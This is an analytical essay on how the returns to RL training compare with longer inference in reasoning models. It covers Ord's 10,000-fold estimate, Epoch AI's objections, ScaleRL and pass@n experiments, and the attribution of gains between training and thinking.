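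## How much RL training matches a given increase in thinking

Sonnet 3.7's lead over Sonnet 3.5 reflects only a first and probably small amount of RL training, which developers have increased many times since. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord concluded that developers must multiply RL compute by 10,000 to match the gain from multiplying inference compute by 100. If so, RL is a poor substitute for longer thinking, and further progress in reasoning will mostly make each query more expensive.

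### Two slopes on one exam

The estimate comes from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. They plot accuracy on the AIME, with one attempt per problem, against the compute used for RL training in one chart and for thinking in the other. The compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, but Ord judged that each covers almost exactly a factor of 100.

He read the two straight lines like this:

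- With 100 times more inference compute, accuracy rises from about 20% to about 80%. That is 60 points, or 30 for each tenfold increase.
- With 100 times more RL compute, accuracy rises from about 33% to about 66%. That is 33 points, or 16.5 for each tenfold increase.

So the RL line is roughly half as steep. On a logarithmic axis, half the slope means twice as many tenfold steps for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold steps of inference and about four of RL, and four tenfold steps make 10,000. The general rule is

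RL factor = (inference factor)^(inference slope ÷ RL slope)

If the ratio of slopes is 2, the RL factor is the square of the inference factor, so small increases in inference are much easier to match than large ones. Matching a doubling of tokens takes 4 times as much RL, and matching a tripling takes 9 times as much.

Evidence for the inference slope also comes from models other than o1. Ord found the same climb from 20% to 80% for Sonnet 3.7 on the Mock AIME, and a similar one for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1. He accepts that some models level off below 80% on some benchmarks, or climb more slowly, as Sonnet 3.7 did on MATH level 5. There is much less evidence for the RL slope, because Ord knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any benchmark except versions of the AIME.

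### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

When OpenAI launched o3, it showed another training curve, measured on a different version of the AIME. The curve covers three orders of magnitude of training for o1 and a fourth for o3. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase in training, close to the 16.5 on the earlier chart.

The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025), Josh You concluded that it was most likely RL compute rather than total training compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25% on the AIME. A model with so little total compute, including pre-training, would probably have done very badly on the test.

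Ord also checked his rule against charts of score by number of tokens. By the rule, o3's tenfold increase in RL over o1 has the same effect as using about 3.2 times as many tokens (the square root of 10), so o1 should need roughly three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. OpenAI's chart shows a gap of about that size. Ord found another threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software.

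The GPT-5 result adds little, because the tenfold increase in GPT-5's RL is only Ord's assumption. The comparison of o1 with o3 is better evidence, although released models differ in more than their RL compute.

These curves may also reflect more than the effect of RL. *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that OpenAI had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude. On Ord's slopes, ten times more RL adds about 15 points and ten times more inference about 30, so RL would account for only a third of the combined gain. Similarly, if o1's answers lengthened during RL as R1-Zero's did, some of the rise on its training chart came from longer thinking, and RL at a fixed token budget would add even less than Ord's slope implies.

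### How precise is the 10,000?

Ord rounded the ratio of slopes to 2. The table shows the results without rounding. Each figure is the increase in RL training needed to match o1's rise from 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference. One column assumes a straight line, and the other assumes the S-curve on which more compute multiplies the odds of success.

| Readings of the RL chart | Straight line | S-curve |
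|---|---|---|
| o1: 33% to 66% over a factor of 100 | 4,300 | 11,000 |
| o3 launch: 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000 | 7,400 | 4,500 |

On the S-curve, going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1. Going from a third to two thirds multiplies them by 4, from 1 to 2 up to 2 to 1. Since 16 is 4 times 4, the hundredfold increase in RL training has to be repeated, which gives the round figure of 10,000. The table has 11,000 because it uses 33% and 66% rather than exact thirds.

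The published readings range from about 4,000 to 11,000, with Ord's figure near the top. That range doesn't include errors in reading the charts. If Ord misread each end of the o1 training line by two points, the straight-line estimate could be as low as 1,750 or as high as 14,000. Small errors have large effects because the slope is in the exponent. It is safer to state the result as a ratio. On this exam, RL needed somewhat under or about twice as many orders of magnitude as inference.

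In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI recommends taking the 10,000 "with a grain of salt". It objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes, that the charts have few points, and that scaling trends are often sensitive to details outsiders can't see. Ord had already answered the first objection in a November 2025 revision of the essay, which added a version of the two charts on which OpenAI had marked relative amounts of compute. The markings confirm the factor of 100 on each chart, and relative amounts are enough to calculate a slope. The other two objections still hold.

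A larger gap in the evidence is that both RL curves come from one type of mathematics exam. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports programming results that are more favorable to RL. OpenAI gave o1 further RL on programming and entered the resulting system, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, and a selection procedure chose up to 50 per problem to submit. It scored 213 points out of 600. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold.

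OpenAI later tried o3 on the same problems. It scored 396 with only 50 submissions per problem, chosen from about 1,000 candidates. Moving to o3 thus raised the score more than a two-hundredfold increase in submissions did, and o3 beat o1-ioi with at most a tenth as many candidates. This is a good reason not to apply the AIME rate to everything, but it doesn't give an alternative rate. Writing many separate programs is a different use of inference from thinking longer about one, o3 may have thought longer about each program, and its training included more recent data.

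### From RL to pre-training

Ord then compared RL with the pre-training that produced the GPT series, in which each new generation used about 100 times as much compute as the last. He took from two older studies that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Squaring the 1,000 to convert from inference to RL gives

100× pre-training ≈ 1,000× inference ≈ 1,000,000× RL

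He calls this an educated guess. The 1,000 is the weaker of the two conversions.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero, a method by which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and a larger tree takes more compute. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute let the program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training compute would reduce the search needed by a factor of about 225. The experiment could not have shown a thousandfold reduction, because the search trees ranged from 1 position to 512.

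The other study is a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, they declined to give precise general figures because techniques and domains vary too much. Their rule of thumb was that each technique for trading training compute against inference compute can save about tenfold, so a hundredfold saving in training would be more than they expected from any single technique.

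Using Jones's 225x instead of 1,000x lowers the increase in RL training that matches one GPT generation from 1,000,000x to about 50,000x. If we also account for uncertainty in the slopes, the increase could be anywhere from about 19,000x to 1,200,000x.

Jones's result is more directly relevant to RL than Ord's use of it suggests, because AlphaZero is a form of RL. Ten times more training replaced 15 times as much search in Hex, whereas ten times more RL replaced about three times as much thinking on the AIME. The difference may be partly because Jones increased the size of the network as well as the length of training. A network of any one size improved for a while and then levelled off, and the best results at higher compute came from larger networks. Reasoning training works on a base model of fixed size, so it is closer to one of Jones's single runs. If that explains the difference, RL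 on a larger base model might keep improving performance for longer than the o1 and o3 curves suggest.

Jones had expected inference to need much less compute than training for the same gain, and was surprised that the two amounts were so close. He explained that inference still needed less because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. The same reasoning applies to language models, since thinking longer only has to help with one problem, while RL has to improve the model's approach to all of them.

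### Why early RL was a bargain

Returns this poor would normally deter a developer, but they didn't at first because RL made up so little of the training cost. If o1's RL cost 1% as much as pre-training and o3's cost 10%, the tenfold increase raised total training cost by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. The resulting model needed a third as many tokens to reach the same score, which Ord calls a great deal for a company that answers billions of queries.

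The 1% is an illustration, but other developers' disclosures suggest that early RL used little compute. Epoch AI's article estimates that the RL stage for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train its original base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was below 0.01%. Both companies had first trained their models on reasoning text written by other models, so they may have needed less RL than OpenAI did. For R1, the article uses an estimate of $1 million, about 20% of the pre-training cost, whereas DeepSeek's own figures come to about 5%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every developer was still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains.

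Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, scaling it up no longer adds little to total training compute. If each uses 1 unit, the total is 2 units. Using ten times as much RL raises the total to 1 + 10 = 11 units, a factor of 5.5. Each further tenfold increase in RL raises the total almost tenfold.

We can use the earlier example, in which the base model costs $100 million to train and the reasoning model costs 3 cents per query, to estimate when each tenfold increase in RL would pay for itself. Suppose that each increase lets the model answer a 3-cent query equally well for 1 cent.

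| RL spending | Total training cost | Increase in total | Queries needed to recover the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | $101 million to $110 million | 1.09 times | 450 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | $110 million to $200 million | 1.8 times | 4.5 billion |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $200 million to $1.1 billion | 5.5 times | 45 billion |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.1 billion to $10.1 billion | 9.2 times | 450 billion |

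A product with 100 billion queries would still save money overall on the step that multiplies total cost by 5.5, but not on the next one. RL can therefore remain worth buying for some time after it stops being cheap. This depends on users moving to harder problems, so that a typical query costs 3 cents again before each step. If they keep asking the same questions, each step saves less than the one before, and the $900 million step needs about 400 billion queries to break even.

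In late 2025 Ord estimated that developers had increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. xAI seemed to have trained Grok 4 with as much compute for RL as for pre-training, and he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He wrote that for another millionfold increase, xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 processors it used to train Grok 4 with five data centres as large as the original, and use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

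With Jones's exchange rate instead of the million-fold figure, and with pre-training held constant at half of the starting compute, total compute would still rise about 25,000-fold, and xAI would need five billion processors. With either figure, more RL compute alone could not deliver a gain the size of a GPT generation at anything like the measured slope.

Ord's forecast for smaller increases was less firm. In October 2025 he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase in RL. In his November revision he allowed for "another jump or two" from a factor of 10 or 100, after which cheap RL scaling would end. Reasoning models have improved a great deal since, but testing the forecast would require figures for how much RL went into them.

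Josh You had predicted a slowdown for simpler reasons, without estimating a slope. OpenAI released o3 only four months after o1, and RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months once it made up a large part of all training compute. He thought RL might reach that share within a year, after which its growth would fall to the overall rate of about fourfold a year. By Ord's rule, a fourfold increase in RL compute is worth a doubling of tokens, whereas the step from o1 to o3 was worth a tripling in four months. Josh You was still more optimistic than Ord about the near term and expected large gains from the next few increases. He also thought that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far, in which case progress would not necessarily slow when compute growth did. But he warned that developers could run short of suitable problems to train on.

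### Better methods and higher ceilings

Epoch AI's more important objection to the 10,000 figure is that the RL slope reflects the methods OpenAI was using in 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute while it was such a small part of the total cost, and methods and training tasks have probably improved since. Epoch AI cites an experiment, at much lower compute than o1's, in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. If RL's slope doubled and the inference slope stayed the same, matching 100 times more inference would take 100 times more RL, rather than 10,000 times more.

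Ord's essay gives one argument against this: other leading companies' base and reasoning models were about as good as OpenAI's, so he doubted that any of them had found a notably better way to scale RL. That is reasonable evidence about 2025, but it is indirect because two companies can reach similar scores with very different amounts of compute. It also can't rule out later improvements.

Readers of the essay raised a different objection, that an exchange rate requires both kinds of compute to be able to reach the same score, but inference curves level off. An older model given 100 times more tokens may never solve a problem that a newer one solves, and then no amount of thinking can replace the missing RL. Epoch AI likewise says that RL lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference, including many in METR's collection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's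 *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a similar pattern for training compute in general, with models trained on more compute scoring higher at every token budget.

Ord agrees that RL makes new things possible, but thinks it does so mainly by teaching models to use longer chains of thought well. Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often need more steps, and that more RL does not seem to let the model do more steps per token. On such tasks, RL and longer thinking work together, so it makes little sense to ask how much of one replaces the other. The exchange rate is useful only for problems that the older model could also solve with enough tokens.

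Josh You has also objected that the large rise in token use was a one-off, and that later gains would come from RL. Ord considers the o1 and o3 curves an answer to this, because at their slope RL adds too little by itself. His answer depends on that slope being accurate, and it does not rule out RL that makes reasoning both better and shorter.

Nobody has fully explained why the slope is so shallow. Ord at first linked it to how little a model learns from each attempt. A rollout of thousands of tokens may reveal only whether the answer was right, and he estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training. But, as Ord conceded when a reader raised the point, a constant factor like this shifts a line to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope.

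Ord then suggested a mechanism that would make the slope shallower. R1-Zero's attempts grew longer roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the compute per step grows at the same rate, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. Where accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope against compute. Ord offered the idea tentatively, and it assumes that accuracy depends on the number of steps rather than on how much the model writes in each. If it is right, developers could get a steeper slope by limiting the length of attempts during training, though they would risk losing the long chains of thought that produce much of the benefit.

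## What controlled experiments show about returns to RL training

Since OpenAI published its charts for o1 and o3, other researchers have run RL on models they controlled and recorded compute and scores throughout. The largest of the early studies, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), used more than 400,000 processor-hours on RL runs, mostly with a model of 8 billion weights.

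### A curve with a ceiling

They trained the model on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems but held back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of the 1,000 problems 16 times. Its average score followed an S-curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute so far, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises around that point.

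With the standard settings, the ceiling was 61%, C_mid was 2,542 processor-hours and B was 1.92. On that curve, the model makes 50% of its possible gain by 2,542 hours, 79% by twice that, 93% by four times and 98% by eight times, so further compute adds almost nothing. OpenAI's line for o1 and o3, by contrast, kept rising over four orders of magnitude. One possible reason is that Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the problems fixed and limited each attempt to about 14,000 tokens, whereas OpenAI may have changed all three between o1 and o3.

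The curve also predicted the results of longer runs. In the largest, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 processor-hours, and the results over the next 50,000 closely matched the forecast. This test was easier than it sounds, because the fitted curve had already made 93% of its gain by the halfway point and made only about 5% more by the end. But the choice of curve did affect the estimated ceiling, which was 100% with a power law fitted to the same first half and 64.5% with the S-curve.

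The ceiling depends on the training method. Khatri and colleagues compared their recipe, ScaleRL, with several other developers' recipes, and ScaleRL had the highest ceiling. DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 processor-hours as too many attempts hit the length limit. In an early version of ScaleRL, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. But once they combined all their improvements, removing any one of them hardly changed the ceiling and mostly made training less efficient.

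Three other changes raised the ceiling further.

| ScaleRL run | Processor-hours to half the gain | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches of attempts per step | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Repeated runs gave ceilings within about 2 points of each other, so the 3.5-point gain from longer attempts is probably real. However, with longer attempts the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to its ceiling. The larger model had a higher ceiling and needed less compute, passing the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

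### What the steeper slope means for Ord's ratio

Epoch AI cited ScaleRL, an improved RL method, against Ord's 10,000-fold estimate because its curve rises more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. Khatri and colleagues did not measure how much each trained model gained from extra thinking, so their experiment doesn't give a new ratio. A recipe that makes RL more effective might also teach the model to use long chains of thought better, which would steepen the slopes for both training and inference. They also measured compute in processor-hours, and part of ScaleRL's advantage comes from keeping processors busy while the slowest attempts finish. Some of the steeper slope therefore reflects better use of the hardware rather than more learning from each calculation.

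An S-curve flattens near its ceiling, so two recipes can also differ greatly at one level of compute simply because one has already levelled off. Comparing recipes with similar ceilings is fairer. Replacing ScaleRL's rule for updating the model with an older one left the ceiling about the same and lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If an improvement of that size applied to o1's RL slope but not its inference slope, Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to about 3,300. Several such improvements could lower it much more. Near the ceiling, however, no amount of extra RL of the same kind would match a large gain from longer thinking.

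### Returns depend on the base model

Ord's ratio also uses the same RL slope for every base model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this assumption with chess, where it was practical to vary both stages of training. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, showed them written-out move sequences, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

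Over the range tested, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly constant number of points. This gain was larger for models pre-trained on more games, rising about linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data. A language model with 1 billion weights, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern when RL was applied at 14 stages of its pre-training, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. So better pre-training raises both the starting point for RL and the gain from each further tenfold increase in RL compute. If this holds for much larger models, a slope measured on OpenAI's 2024 models would understate the returns to RL on a stronger base model.

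Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied game-playing programs in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* and found that the best network size grew by a factor of about 2.7 for each tenfold increase in RL compute. This fits Jones's finding with Hex that the performance of a fixed-size network eventually levels off.

It is hard to tell from a training curve when returns will run out. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights for 200 steps and fitted both a straight line on a logarithmic axis and an S-curve. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to 350 steps, almost doubling the compute. A version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a version trained on mathematics and code began to level off. The straight lines for o1 and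 o3 therefore give little information about how near those models were to a ceiling. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

Developers have also reported sustained gains from RL training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes gains that rose with the logarithm of RL training over thousands of steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the same logarithmic trend, also measured in steps. As with R1-Zero, if attempts grew longer during training, each step would use more compute, and the slope against compute would be shallower than the slope against steps.

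Meta's RL rewarded correct answers but penalised thinking time. Meta also reported that, on the AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally lengthened its reasoning again and scored higher still. The first and last phases fit Ord's view that RL works largely by teaching models to use more inference. In the middle phase, RL reduced the inference needed to solve problems, a benefit that a chart of accuracy against RL compute would not show.

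### One bit per attempt

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates how many bits of information a model can learn per token from pre-training and from RL. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 if the model has learned how common each token is. A model that has learned to predict text well gains perhaps 3 bits from seeing the actual next token. As a rough check, Ord assumes GPT-4 has about a trillion weights, which could store about 30 trillion bits, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token.

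A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit. If the chance of success is p, the average information is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and only 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%, so the model learns little from very easy or very hard problems. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, RL provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 1/30,000 of the 3 bits per token from pre-training. Ord thinks tasks at the limit of what models could do in 2025 might take a million tokens, which would reduce the ratio to about 1/3,000,000.

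DeepSeek's figures show how little information RL rewards can contain in total. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so its correctness rewards contained at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. Assuming 3 bits per token, pre-training had given its base model about 44 trillion bits, more than eight million times as much. R1-Zero's AIME score still rose by 62 points during RL.

That result is hard to explain if all bits are equally useful. Much of what a model learns in pre-training has nothing to do with mathematics, such as, in Ord's example, the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. But a bit about whether a solution worked concerns the skill the developer wants to improve. If a model already knows eight ways to approach a problem, three bits are enough in principle to identify the best one. The base model that Zhang and colleagues studied gained 3 points just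 from beginning its answers with a different word, which also suggests that a little information can matter a great deal.

Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn, and that partial credit could provide more than one bit per attempt. He suspects that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what RL teaches more than the depth. Pre-training improved models on thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen, whereas RL may mostly improve those developers train on. Results from Cheng and colleagues, who trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, give this some support. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

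### New abilities or more reliable answers

If RL works by selecting among approaches already available to the base model, the base model should find the same answers given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing pass@n, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct, before and after RL. They used Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and gave both versions of each model the same prompts and the same limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt on mathematics.

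The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the base version of the 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. The model became more reliable on many problems but stopped solving some it had occasionally solved before.

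Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on AIME problems that it solved less than 5% of the time and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could clearly judge. They found the same crossover on programming tasks, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass every test by chance. They also measured how likely the base model was to generate the RL-trained model's solutions and concluded that it could already have produced them.

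The experiment can't show what much longer RL training would do, a question Yue and colleagues left open. Mingjie Liu and colleagues studied it in ProRL (2025). According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 RL steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 processor-hours and several techniques to keep the training stable. The model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model and matched larger models on some benchmarks.

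Cheng and colleagues later found that RL had narrowed the range of problems a model could solve on one test and widened it for the same trained model on another. On the 2024 AIME, RL on mathematics raised their Qwen model's pass@1 but lowered its pass@1024. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the change in pass@1024 on a programming benchmark. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the base model, the training problems and the test.

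A higher pass@1024 does not prove that RL has taught the model something new. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 independent attempts and RL raises this to once in 1,000. Pass@1 barely changes, but pass@1024 rises from about 10% to 64%. Cheng and colleagues also found that 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model never uses these approaches, because an approach it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples.

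Shen and colleagues could examine the model's probabilities directly in chess because each position has a limited number of legal moves. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices. It also strengthened wrong moves. Pass@1 kept rising with more RL, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model. By contrast, Meta reports that both rose steadily for Muse Spark on its training problems. Meta's result does not contradict Yue and colleagues, who found that base models often overtook RL-trained ones only with far more than 16 attempts.

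Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A base model that finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts is able to find it in one sense, but few customers would pay for that many attempts.

### Paying for reliability in training or at inference

Where RL mainly turns pass@n into pass@1, it achieves in training what a developer could otherwise achieve by sampling more answers at inference. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1 of 20 attempts and RL raises this to 1 in 2. The base model would need 14 independent attempts to have the same chance of finding a correct answer. If it had started at 1 in 10,000, it would need about 6,900. The amount of inference that RL replaces therefore depends heavily on how rarely the base model was correct, and a single estimate for a whole benchmark averages over very different problems.

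By this measure, the RL that Yue and colleagues studied achieved only part of the possible gain. Across six RL algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 on new problems of the same kind remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. But that comparison assumes that someone can pick out the correct answer from 256 attempts. RL uses the answer key during training, so the trained model can give a better first answer when no key exists. When nobody can check the answer, raising the chance that the first attempt is right from 5% to 50% is very useful, whereas having a correct solution somewhere among 14 attempts may not help much.

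## Whether the two gains can be separated

Ord credited RL with 6 points of the MATH gain and longer thinking with 28 by adding the training first and the extra tokens second. Adding them in the opposite order might give very different figures. Ord couldn't check this because Epoch AI's data include no score for Sonnet 3.5 using 30 times its usual number of tokens.

### Why the order matters

Call the score S(R, L), where R is the amount of RL training and L is the number of tokens the model writes per problem. RL usually raises L as well, so a small increase in training changes the score in two ways:

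gain = effect of RL at fixed length + (effect of each extra token × extra tokens the model now writes)

The effect at fixed length is the RL boost, and the product in brackets is the inference boost. This division isn't clean, because RL changes how much extra tokens help as well as how many the model writes. A trained model can use extra tokens to check its work or try another approach, while a base model often stops early or repeats itself.

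The table illustrates the problem with four scores on MATH level 5, given as points above Sonnet 3.5's actual score. Three come from Ord's chart. The 8 is invented because nobody knows how much the base model would gain from a longer budget.

| | Usual length | 30 times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 8 (assumed) |
| RL-trained model | 6 | 34 |

If RL comes first, it adds 6 points and longer thinking then adds 28. If longer thinking comes first, it adds 8 points and RL then adds 26. Longer thinking therefore accounts for 82% of the 34-point total in the first order and 24% in the second. The gains from each change alone sum to only 14 points. The other 20 appear only when a model has both, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

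In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such gains among members of a group who earn more together than apart. Each member receives the average of what it adds over every order in which the members could join. With two orders, longer thinking gets (28 + 8) ÷ 2 = 18 points and RL gets (6 + 26) ÷ 2 = 16. Each factor therefore gets what it achieves alone plus half of the interaction.

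Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, such as that the shares must add up to the total and that a factor that never changes the score must get nothing. These conditions describe a fair division, and no experiment could show that half of the 20 points is really due to RL. The Shapley value is therefore a convention, useful mainly when someone requires a single number.

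That number also depends heavily on the missing score. If the base model would gain x points from the longer budget, the Shapley share for longer thinking is (28 + x) ÷ 2 points. This is 41% of the total if x is 0 and 82% if x is 28. At 28, the order no longer matters because both models gain equally from the extra tokens. Ord's 82% is therefore the highest possible answer, unless a base model can gain more from extra tokens than a trained one.

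Some of the interaction may come from the unit of measurement. Suppose two improvements each triple the odds of success, with or without the other. Starting from 50%, either one alone raises the score to 75%, and both together raise it to 90%. The combined gain is 40 percentage points, 10 fewer than the sum of the two separate gains, even though there is no interaction in log-odds.

### Experiments that fill in the missing scores

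One way to give a base model a longer budget is to raise its token limit, but this does little if the model stops well before the limit. Another is to spend the tokens on many short attempts, as Shojaee and colleagues did with DeepSeek's V3. In their results, V3 with a long budget would do as well as R1 on MATH if someone could recognise the right answers.

In *s1*, a paper from January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues controlled how long a model reasoned, using a method they call budget forcing. They started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by one of Google's reasoning models. The fine-tuning involved no RL and took 26 minutes on 16 processors. When the model tried to stop reasoning, their program replaced the marker that ends the reasoning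 with the word "Wait", which made the model continue. To shorten the reasoning, the program inserted the marker early.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With "Wait" added as well | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Forcing the model to continue added 7 points on the AIME, which is two problems out of 30, and less on the other tests. Fine-tuning added 23 points on the AIME, much of it presumably because the model now wrote long chains of thought. Sampling up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model and taking the most common one did not match the fine-tuned model's score.

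This result is hard to place in the four-way table. Seven processor-hours is very little training, so one could call the fine-tuned model a base model that has learned to use a long budget. Longer thinking would then account for up to 30 points on the AIME before any RL. But the examples came from a model that Google had trained to reason, so the fine-tuned model may have gained some of the benefit of that training. Base and trained models differ by degree, so the split between the two gains depends on where a researcher draws the line.

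A trained model's score at short length is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues found that it depends on how a researcher keeps the answers short. Even the two versions of L1 differed by 5 points at about the same length. In Ord's method, a difference of that size could nearly double or nearly eliminate a 6-point RL boost.

### Turning inference into training

The *s1* experiment is a small example of distillation. In distillation, a developer has a strong model reason at length about many problems, keeps the good answers and trains another model on them. The developer runs the long inference once, and the second model's weights retain part of the benefit.

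Suppose a developer generates a million solutions of 20,000 tokens each to train a new model. At $10 per million tokens, that costs $200,000. If the new model can answer as well as its predecessor with 3,000 fewer tokens, each query costs 3 cents less, and the developer recovers the money after about 7 million queries. The developer has paid once, during training, for a gain that used to add to the cost of every query. A researcher who compared the two models at equal length would attribute the gain to training, even though most of the money was spent on inference.

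DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen base model of 32 billion weights by training it on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had helped to produce. The distilled model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while direct RL on the same base model, for more than 10,000 steps, reached only 47.0%. The distilled model still wrote long chains of thought. Distillation had taught it to use inference well, which does not by itself make queries cheaper. To save tokens, a developer would also have to train on shortened reasoning or reward brevity.

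Distillation can also make the baseline before RL unclear, because a base model trained on an older reasoning model's output, as DeepSeek's V3 was, already has some of that model's skill. Ord's forecast that inference costs will slow progress therefore depends partly on how much of each generation's reasoning developers can train into the next generation's weights.

### Comparing one generation with the next

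Ord thinks the more important test would compare generations of reasoning models. Ten times more RL might raise the line of score against tokens, shift it to the left or make it steeper, and would probably also let the model use longer chains of thought. Ord notes that the slope usually seems to stay the same on the ARC-AGI leaderboard. If so, the two gains interact little at lengths both generations can use, because a tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of points to each generation's score. They would interact mainly at lengths that only the newer model can use productively.

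Ord did not attempt the comparison because companies improve many things between releases. Any gain from a better base model or better data would look like a gain from RL. OpenAI's customers often don't know which base model they are using. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, each product is some base model plus an undisclosed number of rounds of reasoning training and distillation. Outsiders use prices and knowledge cutoff dates to guess which models share a base.

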